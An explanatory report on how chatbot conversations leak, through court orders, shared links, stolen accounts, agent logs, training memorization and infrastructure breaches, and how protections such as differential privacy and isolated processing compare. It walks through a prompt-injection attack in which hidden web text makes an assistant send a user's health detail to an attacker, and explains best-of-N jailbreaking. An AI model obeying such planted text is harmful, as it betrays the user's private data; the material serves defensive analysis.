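A court can order a company to keep chats it would otherwise delete. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement over the use of their articles. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including chats that users had deleted.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most customers of its API. It didn't cover Enterprise, Edu or customers with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI didn't store. If someone deleted a ChatGPT conversation that June, it disappeared from their view as usual, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

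The obligation ended on September 26, 2025. In October, OpenAI said it was still holding a limited set of data from April to September because the *New York Times* continued to demand it. A chat that a user deleted in May could therefore still have been in storage in October, several months after the usual 30 days.

The publishers also wanted to see conversations, and on November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business, education and API customers. In December, Wang refused to reconsider, finding that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*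 (2025).

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that he found Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these logs in the ordinary course of business, so the 20 million chats covered by the order are at most about 0.2% of them.

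In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. The publishers presumably want to find out how often it did so. A dispute partly about memorization has led a court to order the copying of more than 100 million chat records, most of which probably have nothing to do with newspapers.

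In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting some of the logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). By early November both sides were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main questions without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

None of this was a breach, and the recipients are lawyers and experts bound by a protective order that limits what they may do with the data. Deleting chats may still have helped. The 20 million conversations were all at least five months old when the preservation order arrived, so a chat from that period that its user had deleted promptly was probably already gone.

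It is harder to judge how well removing names protects the people in the sample. Zaman and Garimella tested a related question. They excluded messages in which users openly stated traits such as age or gender, then asked a model to infer those traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It was often wrong about people who didn't fit stereotypes, misclassifying half of the women as men and failing to identify anyone over 45.

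A colleague might recognize Tom without any help from a model after reading that the user drives a delivery van, has just learned he has epilepsy and is afraid to tell his manager. Knowing only that the user is probably a man in Britain isn't enough to find him.

### Shared links, stolen accounts and authorized readers

Many chatbots have a share button, which puts a copy of a conversation on a web page. Search engines can list that page unless the company blocks them, even if the user sends the link to only one friend. Mireshghallah and Li report that Google indexed shared ChatGPT conversations in this way, and that more than 370,000 Grok conversations became publicly searchable.

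In July 2026, people found shared Claude conversations in Google's results too, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026), even though the problem was well known by then. Nobody had to break in, because the users had shared the conversations themselves. Many had probably meant to show a conversation to a few people and didn't realize that strangers could find it by searching for a phrase in it.

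A stolen password gives a thief access to everything in one account. Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 225,000 OpenAI credentials that appeared on criminal marketplaces. The donors in Zaman and Hoque's study had an average of 169 conversations each. If every stolen credential had opened a different account with that many conversations, buyers could have read 38 million. The real number must be much lower, since such collections contain duplicates and old passwords, and nobody has shown how many buyers read the chats. This kind of theft doesn't require a mistake by OpenAI, and it may never appear in a company's breach report.

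Human reviewers at Google, some employed by contractors, read a subset of Gemini chats to improve Google's services and check for abuse. Google disconnects the chats from users' accounts before sending them to contractors, and it warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Turning off the activity setting stops future chats from going to reviewers for product improvement, but not for safety checks.

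Employers can also have access to conversation logs. Tech Times UK, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that administrators of the business versions of ChatGPT and Claude can see employees' chats and files, depending on the service. If an employee asks about their epilepsy on a work account, their employer may be able to read the chat, even if the employee was worried about the employer finding out.

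Police and courts can ask the company for a log, and a chatbot conversation doesn't have the legal protection of a talk with a doctor or lawyer. The *Washington Post* found a dozen proceedings over two years in which chatbot logs appeared in public court records. In many of them, investigators took the chats from the user's own device, so a shorter retention period at the company might have made no difference. A dozen is small compared with the number of people who use chatbots, but the count leaves out requests that never reached a public record.

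In a survey by DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy, 75% of respondents didn't know or weren't sure that law enforcement could subpoena their chats. One in three said they had told a chatbot secrets they had kept from people they trust.

### Assistants that remember and connect to other accounts

Many chatbots now use old conversations to answer new ones, so stored chats matter even when nobody reads the log. ChatGPT's memory, for example, keeps short notes about the user. Zaman and Hoque searched the message just before each note in their donors' histories for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages. They found no such request for over 95% of the notes. A keyword search can miss indirect requests, but it is unlikely to have missed enough to change the conclusion that ChatGPT saved most notes without being asked.

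The notes can be more revealing than the conversations behind them. According to Zaman and Hoque, the memory system tended to record passing remarks about symptoms as lasting facts about a diagnosis. Tom might have asked one evening whether a strange episode while driving could be a seizure. A note reading "User has epilepsy" would leave out his uncertainty and the date.

An attacker may be able to get at such notes through prompt injection. Mireshghallah and Li draw attention to a combination of three abilities: the assistant can see private data, it reads text from strangers, and it can send data out. Here is how an attack on Tom could work if his assistant had all three:

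1. Tom asks it to compare van insurance policies, and it opens a web page that an attacker controls.
2. Invisible text on the page instructs it to load an image from a web address that ends with whatever it knows about the user's health.
3. The assistant treats the text as part of its task and requests an address ending in "epilepsy".
4. The attacker's server records the request, including that last word.

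Tom never mentioned epilepsy in this conversation, and the information may have come from one two years earlier. The same trick can also expose data in connected accounts. The flaw Radware found in ChatGPT's research agent exposed Gmail data, most of which nobody had typed into a chatbot.

Companies are fairly open about this risk. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly", and that custom connected apps may expose passwords and devices to unauthorized access. Memory can also cause a leak without an attacker. Mireshghallah and Li give the example of a chatbot in voice mode saying a private detail aloud in public.

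### Working keys and company files in agents' logs

An agent is an assistant that uses other software to carry out tasks, such as fixing code or booking a trip. An ordinary chat log contains what the user chose to type, but an agent's log can also contain whatever the agent opened during the task, including material the user may not have looked at.

According to Google's notice, when Gemini works in a browser on Google's servers, Google may collect screen captures and the cookies that keep the user logged in to websites. If a log containing these cookies leaked, an attacker could use them, like the credentials in Cursor's stolen sessions, to break into other services.

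When users give a chatbot company files, the logs can include personal information about people who never used it. If a manager asks an agent to tidy a folder of sick notes from 40 employees, the log may contain their names and illnesses, and those employees have no account from which to delete them.

Agents' logs can also last longer than ordinary ones. Mistral AI normally keeps data from its API for 30 days, but its policy is to keep data from its Agents API until the customer closes the account. Storing an agent's earlier steps is useful because the agent often needs them to continue a task, but this rarely requires keeping them for years.

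A short retention period does less to protect credentials than to protect personal secrets. At the rate that Zaman and Garimella found, Tom's 30-day log would have one or two messages with credentials, and his five-year log would have about 100. Many of the credentials in the longer log would no longer work, because people change passwords and companies replace keys. The newest ones are the most useful to a thief, and they are in both logs. The thieves whom Dragos caught tried some of its planted keys within hours. Exposing Tom's epilepsy, by contrast, may harm him as much in five years as it would today.

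### A second leak through training

Deleting a chat at Anthropic keeps it out of future training, but does not remove it from training runs already under way or from finished models. If a user allows training in January, the company trains a model on the chat in March and the user deletes the chat in April, the copy in the account is gone by the end of May. Whatever the model learned from the chat remains as long as the model is in use, though this is probably very little for a single conversation.

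Agents could make this problem worse because they repeat the same actions. A coding agent may open the same settings file at the start of every session, and any key in that file could appear in hundreds of logs, perhaps often enough for a model to memorize it. A careful company would remove duplicates and scan for credentials before training, but Cursor's stolen sessions show that such scans miss some credentials. Keys do reach public collections of training text. Mireshghallah and Li cite a search that found about 12,000 working keys and passwords in the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Of these keys and passwords, 63% appeared on more than one page.

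Chats can also end up in another company's training data. Once a shared conversation is on a public web page, any developer collecting text from the web can copy it. This can happen even if the user turned off training in their own chatbot's settings and meant to share the conversation with only one person.

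## What each protection stops and how well it has been shown to work

Most protections work against only one of the two kinds of leak. For example, removing repeated pages from training data would not have helped Codeway's users, and a correct database rule would not have kept the football coach's number out of a model.

| Protection | Against memorization | Against infrastructure breaches |
|---|---|---|
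| Removing duplicates | Helps with repeated text | No effect |
| Output filters | Block some word-for-word copies | No effect |
| Differential privacy | Limits what a model can reveal about any one record | No effect |
| Access rules for each user | No effect | Stop one user from reading another's records |
| Short-lived credentials | No effect | Stop a thief from using a stolen key later |
| Checks on suppliers | No effect | Find some weaknesses in advance |
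| Shorter retention | Helps if the chat is gone before training | Leaves less to steal |
| Zero data retention | Keeps the chat out of later training | Leaves little to steal, but doesn't stop live interception |
| Hardware-isolated processing | No effect, unless its software also rules out training | Makes live interception much harder |

The protections that help against both work by storing less. A company can neither lose nor train on text it no longer has.

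### Duplicates and output filters

To remove duplicates, a developer searches the training data for repeated passages and keeps one copy of each. In the experiment that cut memorized output tenfold, according to Xiong and colleagues, the researchers removed near-copies as well as exact ones. The method is less effective for short details. If forty directories list the coach's number on differently worded pages, the pages share little more than his name and ten digits, so a search for repeated passages would probably keep them all.

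An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it. A filter that compares the answer with an index of protected text can miss a copy with a few words changed. One that looks for patterns, such as phone numbers, can't distinguish a pharmacy's number from a private person's. A user might also get around either kind by asking for the digits spelled out as words. Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of a Harry Potter book from three commercial chatbots despite their safeguards. Filters also don't protect memorized text in a stolen copy of the model.

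Changing how a model picks its words doesn't reliably prevent leaks of memorized text. Xiong and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding randomness to word choice nearly doubled the risk of leakage. They also cite evidence from code-writing models that text memorized during fine-tuning usually survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The choice of fine-tuning method matters more. In one comparison, retraining only a model's final layer carried the highest risk, while training small add-on modules carried less.

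### What differential privacy promises

Filters and the removal of duplicates make leaks rarer, but they promise nothing about a particular record. Differential privacy does. Training involves random choices, so the same data could produce many different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

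P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where P stands for probability. Suppose D contains Tom's question about epilepsy, D′ has a blank in its place, and S is every model that would reveal his diagnosis. The formula limits how much more likely such a model becomes because Tom's question was in the data. If ε (epsilon) is 0 and δ is too, the question makes no difference. If ε is 2, a revealing model can be at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The other parameter, δ (delta), is roughly the chance that this limit fails. The promise holds however cleverly an attacker questions the model.

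*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model whose entire training has this guarantee. The guarantee's ε is at most 2 and its δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, about one in nine billion. A record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 780 words.

At each training step, the researchers calculated how each sequence would change the model's weights and shrank any change larger than a fixed cap. They then added the changes together and mixed in random noise, typically about 0.6 times the cap for each weight. This was enough noise to obscure the effect of a single sequence, but each step combined about 518,000 sequences, so the model still learned patterns that most of them shared, such as rules of grammar.

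The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition, because Google's team counted each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate record. Suppose an attacker gets one guess at a random four-digit PIN, which would be right one time in 10,000 if the model had never seen it. With k copies in k different sequences, the multiplier grows from e² to e^(2k):

| Sequences containing the PIN | Multiplier | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
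|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 55 | 0.55% |
| 3 | 403 | 4% |
| 4 | 2,981 | 30% |
| 5 | 22,026 | No limit |

These are upper limits, and the real chances may be far lower. Still, the formula gives no useful guarantee for a coach whose phone number is on forty pages, or for a user who mentions the same illness in a hundred chats. Repetition weakens the guarantee, which makes removing duplicates more valuable. VaultGemma's training data included some documents up to seven times, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times.

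Sinha and colleagues ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages. No continuation matched the training text exactly or came within 10% of it. Every earlier and later Gemma model they compared, all trained without differential privacy, had memorized a detectable amount.

The protection substantially reduces the model's quality. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without the protection, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. Higher scores are better.

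| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| ARC-E, easy school science | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have other causes, since Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller gap in longer answers. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2% for factual accuracy, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, the averages were 39.5% and 50.4%.

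General knowledge probably suffers most because obscure facts, like private ones, appear in only a few training documents. The noise that hides the coach's number can also hide the name of a minor composer.

A company can avoid some of this loss by applying differential privacy only when it fine-tunes an existing model. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves everything the model memorized earlier unprotected. But if a company trains on its users' chats, most of the private text may enter during fine-tuning. Neither approach protects the training files, so whoever copied Cursor's files would have got the same text with or without differential privacy.

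### Access rules, credentials and suppliers

No one seems to have measured the protections against infrastructure breaches as precisely as Google measured VaultGemma. The best evidence comes from incidents in which one company had a protection and another didn't.

An access rule for each user, like the owner rule in the Firebase example, would have closed the holes at McHire and Bondu. But it only restricts people who come in through the app. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that in a traditional cloud service, every application server holds a credential for the whole database, so an intruder who takes over one server can read Tom's chats even if Tom hasn't logged in for a year. Restricting where a credential works can help, as Okta's list of approved internet addresses did in the Drift attack.

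Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them if they are stolen. The cookie stolen from the Paradox developer at the end of June was due to expire in December. A one-day limit would have given the thief a day to use it instead of about five months. But some of the thieves in October 2026 tested stolen keys within half an hour, so even a one-hour key would not have kept them out. A short-lived access token also protects little if the thief takes the refresh token.

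Checks on suppliers have a mixed record. Paradox passed two audits and still had an account with the password 123456. Apple commissioned Ernst & Young to examine its cloud AI system, and Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers the controls on server setup from May 2025 to April 2026. Such an audit can only find faults within its scope. Planting canaries, as Dragos did, tests what a supplier does with a request. Sending a supplier less data limits what a breach can expose, even if every check fails. The thieves who breached Mixpanel got no OpenAI chats because Mixpanel never had any.

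Shorter retention needs little experimental proof. At Bondu, it protected the children's older audio recordings but not the transcripts, which the company kept.

Zero data retention goes further, but it has exceptions even when the provider keeps its word. OpenAI's developer documentation lists several. Uploaded files, batches of requests and saved conversations stay until the customer deletes them. Encrypted intermediate results can remain on the processing machine for up to 24 hours, and data sent to outside tools that the model calls is subject to those tools' own rules. The exception for batches is a concern because leftover batch files in the Fireworks breach may have held Notion's chats. Anthropic's zero-retention agreements still let it keep the results of its automated safety checks.

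### Processing that the operator can't easily watch

Zero data retention is a promise about what happens after a request, while hardware-isolated processing is meant to keep the operator from reading the request at all. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes one common form, in which the hardware encrypts memory with keys that the host computer's operating system never has. The hardware also produces a signed record of which software started, which a customer can check before sending anything, a process called attestation.

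Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI tasks too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. If Tom asks his phone to summarize the clinic letter and the phone sends the job to the cloud, the request goes through these steps:

1. The phone gets a list of available servers and checks that each runs software on a public list of Apple's releases.
2. It encrypts the letter so that only those servers can read it.
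3. The request passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
4. Apple's gateway checks a one-time token, which shows that the phone may use the service but not whose phone it is.
5. A server decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

Splitting the work this way leaves each party with a different view:

| Party | What it can see |
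|---|---|
| Relay company | The phone's internet address, but not the letter |
| Apple's gateway and load balancer | The token and which model the request needs, but not the letter or the address |
| The server that runs the model | The whole letter and the summary, in plain text |
| Apple's staff | Only logs and performance figures of types approved in advance |

The server has to decrypt the user's message because the model can't work on encrypted text. Apple gave its staff no remote login to these servers, and each restart destroys the key to that server's stored data.

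This design would probably have defeated attackers who copied requests as they entered a provider's systems, which is what Dragos thinks happened in October. It would not have helped Codeway's users, because their app needed a database of old chats to display to them, and Private Cloud Compute keeps no chat history.

WhatsApp has a similar system on AMD and NVIDIA hardware, which Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) documents.

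### What outsiders found in Apple's system

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and sent their own requests to the service. They found no sign that earlier requests influenced later answers, which fits Apple's claim that the servers don't keep requests after answering them. But they point out that cryptography can't force a server to delete anything, so users depend on the software to do it. Apple publishes the compiled programs but not all of the source code, and outsiders can't rebuild the programs from source to check that the two match.

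The researchers also found that Apple's servers accepted the same "one-time" token two to five times, and accepted tokens from a different Mac. These faults weaken Apple's control over who uses the service, but they don't let anyone read another person's requests. Another detail could be used to link requests from the same device, but only the server processing them receives all the information needed.

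Attestation lets the phone check which program is running, but someone still has to work out what the program does. Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrate this limit in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*. They built a small imitation of Apple's system with two approved programs that processed photographs. Both passed the same checks and returned identical pictures, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of numbers per photo, from which the researchers could rebuild a small version of the photo almost perfectly. The experiment doesn't suggest that Apple does this, and a real program of that kind would also have to survive inspection by outside experts, since Apple publishes its server software.

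A security researcher named Drinor found a flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, a malicious archive could place a settings file on a server as it started up, and the file could redirect the server's logs to an outsider. The logs showed which app had made a request, the prompt's length and how quickly the model answered. Attestation did not detect the change because it covered the programs but not this settings file. Drinor tested the attack only in Apple's research environment and received $150,000. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software flaws, notes that an attacker would have needed a privileged network position and that Apple has fixed the flaw.

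Someone with physical access to a server can also break its hardware isolation. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's isolation systems by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. With those keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass NVIDIA's attestation. A customer's software could then encrypt a request for a machine that the attacker can read. The attack, called TEE.fail, is therefore more of a threat from a dishonest data center employee than from someone with a stolen password.

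That has mattered more to Apple since June 2026, when the company extended its service from its own chips to Intel and NVIDIA hardware in Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company doesn't rely on the isolation hardware alone. It also keeps a ledger of every machine and, for the most sensitive components, requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer.

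### Deleting logs and catching misuse

A provider that keeps no data is also less able to detect misuse of its models. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt. If a safeguard has an independent 99.5% chance of blocking each version, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. A system that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it can't link the 300 attempts to the same person.

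Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that stored traffic helps detect the use of stolen customer credentials. Deleting logs can therefore make this kind of infrastructure breach harder to discover. But a provider can sometimes detect it without the text of the requests. In October, a thief made about 800,000 requests with one key, which a count of requests per key would have revealed.

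It is hard to say how much misuse would go unnoticed if conversations weren't stored. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but not how many bans depended on old messages. The total shows that enforcement is a large operation, but we can't tell from it how long logs need to be kept.

Anthropic's Clio lets a provider learn from conversations without having staff read them. It extracts general patterns, leaves out any group below a minimum size, and runs automated checks for private details. Its results might show that thousands of people ask about health and work, but not that three van drivers in one town have asked about epilepsy. This suits research on how people use a chatbot. It is much less useful for stopping an attacker, because the provider needs to know whose account to close and Clio is designed to leave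 out information about individual users. The conversations must also be stored while the analysis runs.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed systems for business customers that check stored conversations automatically while keeping their own staff from reading them. They differ in who receives the warning:

- **Anthropic.** Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for serious misuse over a rolling period and send the warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce this in stages in autumn 2026, after more than 100 customers had helped with the design.
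- **OpenAI.** In its Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives the category and severity of a problem but not the text. The customer can see the full alert and may share the conversation to appeal. Images that a filter flags as possible child abuse are an exception, and OpenAI keeps those for human review.

OpenAI now describes its system in its documentation, but it also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. In one form of withdrawal, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs that its staff normally can't review. In another, used to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read flagged conversations.

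Neither company has published evidence of how much misuse its system catches compared with ordinary monitoring. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Appeals are hard to handle, for example, when the company that closed an account can't read what the customer wrote.

When customers store their own logs, a thief who broke into Anthropic would no longer find every customer's conversations in one place. But each customer has to protect its own copy, and one with a badly configured storage bucket could leak it, as 302.ai did.

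Apple's Private Cloud Compute keeps almost no logs but can still limit how much someone asks without knowing what they ask. With one device token, Dittmar and colleagues could make roughly 1,000 requests before Apple's servers cut them off until the next day. Sending 400 consecutive requests a day was enough to trigger a separate check that could block a token for a month or two. Apple had not yet implemented the further abuse controls that its design allows. Those controls are perhaps less urgent because the service mostly does narrow jobs such as summarizing an email, and doesn't offer outsiders a general chatbot.

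The new systems from Anthropic and OpenAI are for businesses. Tom has a personal account, with no storage bucket of his own and no security team to receive the warnings, so his chats stay on the company's servers under its ordinary retention rules.

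## Whether research and safety attention is misallocated

The protections against infrastructure breaches may be less well measured than VaultGemma's because researchers have spent their time on memorization. In October 2025, Mireshghallah and Li counted papers to test this and concluded that research priorities don't match the privacy harms people face. Their count is good evidence that AI privacy researchers neglect some problems, but it is weaker evidence that they neglect infrastructure breaches than it appears from the headline figures.

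### What 1,322 papers were about

The papers come from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025: three on security, three on machine learning and two on language processing. Mireshghallah and Li started with 2016 because the paper that introduced a standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy appeared that year. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to pick out the papers on privacy in modern AI and match each to one of their five kinds of privacy incident.

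| Kind of incident | Share | Papers | Topics that count towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage | 48.4% | 640 | Extraction, membership inference, model theft, differential privacy, unlearning |
| Direct chat leakage | 43.6% | 576 | Computing on encrypted data, federated learning, models that run on the user's device, isolated hardware, audits of prompt collection |
| Inference of personal traits | 5.8% | 77 | Profiling users, working out where someone took a photo |
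| Leakage through agents and context | 2.0% | 26 | Prompt injection, leaks from documents a model looks up |
| Aggregation of public facts | 0.2% | 3 | Collecting scattered details about one person |

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and unlearning means trying to remove something the model learned from that data.

The two researchers checked GPT-4.1's work on small samples. They labeled 50 papers from each group of conferences themselves and agreed with its choice of papers in 96% to 100% of cases. They also checked how it assigned 50 papers to the five categories and agreed on 96%.

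That is accurate enough for the two large categories. But 4% of 1,322 is 53 papers, more than the two smallest categories combined, and a random sample of 50 would include only about one paper on leakage through agents. The true share for agents could easily be 1% or 4%, though it is very unlikely to be near 48%.

The count also depends on the period it covers, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and a paper from 2018 could hardly have studied leaks through its agents. The choice of conferences also affects the count. The three smallest categories made up 4.4% of the papers at machine learning conferences, 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language conferences. The count leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where a study of confusing consent screens would be more likely to appear.

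Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal or repeated the count with papers from 2026. The closest thing to an update is *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026), which searched leading conferences from 2023 to 2026 for papers on privacy and language models. Many of the papers it found still dealt with differential privacy and federated learning, but it doesn't report what share they made up, so it can't show whether the balance has changed.

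### How little of this research concerns actual breaches

Most of the topics in the direct chat leakage category are ways to avoid collecting data in one place, but most chatbot companies do collect it that way. The category's 43.6% share may therefore not answer the complaint, even though it is almost as large as the share for training data.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. If Fireworks had been able to process Notion's transcripts in this form, the thieves would have copied unreadable files. Mireshghallah and Li accept that this would work in principle, but say it can be too slow and inconvenient to use. Federated learning trains a shared model on users' own devices, so their raw data stays there. It might have kept Cursor's agent sessions out of a central training collection. It would not have protected Codeway's users, because their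 app needed a database to show them their old chats.

The category also includes hardware-isolated processing, which Apple already uses, and audits of what companies collect. Those topics are more closely related to the leaks that have happened. Mireshghallah and Li don't break the 576 papers down any further, so it isn't clear how many would have helped in any known breach.

The count has a second gap, because GPT-4.1 selected only papers about privacy in AI. A paper on why app developers publish insecure database rules could help chatbot users as much as anyone, but it would have been left out unless it also dealt with AI. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found that only 88 of 1,549 papers were about adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on models.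 The other 94% covered the rest of computer security. Some of that work presumably protects chat databases, but nobody has counted how much.

The 48.4% for training data leakage also covers more than memorization. It includes model theft, in which an attacker copies a model by asking it questions, and that need not reveal anyone's personal data. Help Net Security's *Most AI privacy research looks the wrong way* summarizes the argument as a claim that most technical studies target memorization, but even the whole category is slightly less than half.

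Mireshghallah and Li are more concerned about the three small categories than about infrastructure breaches, which they don't think are the most neglected problem. These categories include an assistant that strangers can trick into sending out private data and a model that guesses where someone lives from an ordinary photo. They also describe a ChatGPT research tool that found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code, which matters because websites ask for pets' names in security questions. In a talk, *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah said more bluntly that the privacy problems of AI agents no longer lie in memorized training text.

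The 2.0% for agents may be too low, because many researchers treat prompt injection as a security problem, and GPT-4.1 would probably have left out papers on it that never discussed privacy. Even if the true share were five times as high, it would amount to about 130 papers, a fifth of the number on training data leakage.

### The case that researchers study the wrong attacks

Part of the complaint concerns research on memorization itself. Mireshghallah and Li call word-for-word leaks of pre-training data an "overrated" threat, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times, and consider fine-tuning a real and understudied risk. They cite an experiment in which fine-tuning raised the memorization rate from at most 5% to between 60% and 75%. Borkar and colleagues measured a rate of about 4% on chats and emails, so the result depends on the set-up.

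*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* supports the point about fine-tuning. It studies the memorization of personal details that appear only in a model's input and are irrelevant to its task, such as a patient's name in a letter that the model is learning to sort by department, and it describes this risk as largely unexplored. However, it also notes that models can memorize text they have seen only once, so "overrated" may go too far for pre-training data, even though rare details seldom come out.

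Many academic attacks on AI use gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would change a model's output. An attacker can use them to find, for example, a tiny change that makes a spam filter accept spam. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for real incidents involving gradient-based attacks and found none.

They then obtained data from a security company that used AI to detect phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority simply looked different from anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

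Their explanation is largely that real attackers use whichever working method takes the least money and time. Yet only three of the papers they reviewed gave the cost of an attack in money, and none counted the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the first- and third-place teams both relied on their knowledge of phishing.

Carroll and Curry tried prompt injection on McDonald's hiring bot and failed, then got in with the password 123456. Thieves took the Drift tokens and the Fireworks files without needing to know how a language model works. Research might miss such attacks because, as Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues write in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, academics often study a model in isolation, while companies use it as one part of a larger system.

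But the comparison with memorization is imperfect, because extracting memorized data is practical. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains that gradient attacks are impractical against the systems that watch company networks for intruders, because outsiders can't see inside the model and the system isn't designed to answer their questions. A chatbot answers anyone, and Nasr and colleagues needed only about $200 worth of queries to extract training data from ChatGPT. If thieves aren't doing the same, it is more likely because it isn't profitable. The $200 bought random strangers' details that had already been on the web, whereas anyone who found DeepSeek's open database could have read private chats and secret keys for free.

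Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". An attack that evades a filter unnoticed won't reach an incident database, and neither will most leaks of memorized text.

Privacy harms reported in the news also tend to involve simple methods. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (Veitch, Shem and colleagues, 2026) collected 257 privacy incidents from 2024 coverage by six American, British and Australian news outlets. Attacks that caused psychological or physical harm usually needed no more than an average person's resources, such as a GPS tracker for stalking or an app that makes fake nude images from a photo. The companies best able to prevent these harms had the least incentive to do so.

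Veitch and colleagues excluded data breaches, the kind of leak at issue here, from their study of neglected harms, partly because breaches might have overwhelmed the other harms. Their results support the view that privacy research is poorly matched to common harms, but they can't show where breaches rank among those harms.

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, criticizes a different imbalance. Among 1,162 papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security, papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defenses by 1.24 to 1. In another 21 surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1. Zhang says the literature offers few protections that people can use. That criticism also applies to much of the research on direct chat leakage, even though that research is largely about defenses.

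### Engineering, spending and prevention

Infrastructure breaches arguably don't need much research. Engineers have known for decades how to check whether a user may open a record, and advice to replace a password like 123456 would not be a new finding. Memorization is less well understood, so it may be reasonable for it to receive a larger share of the papers even if it causes less harm.

The size of a risk can't determine how many papers it deserves, because the value of another paper depends on how much harm it can prevent. Suppose breaches do ten times as much harm as memorization. If another paper on breaches would prevent 0.01% of their harm, and another on memorization would prevent 0.2% of its harm, the memorization paper would prevent twice as much harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

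Still, a known problem can remain unsolved. Google warns developers about the any-user rule in its documentation, yet Harry found the Firebase mistake in 103 of 200 apps. Researchers could study why developers keep making it and whether a safer default would stop them. They could also study how a customer can check that a supplier deletes prompts. The best test of that so far came from a company, Dragos, but the study of trackers by Bekos and colleagues shows that academics can do this kind of work too.

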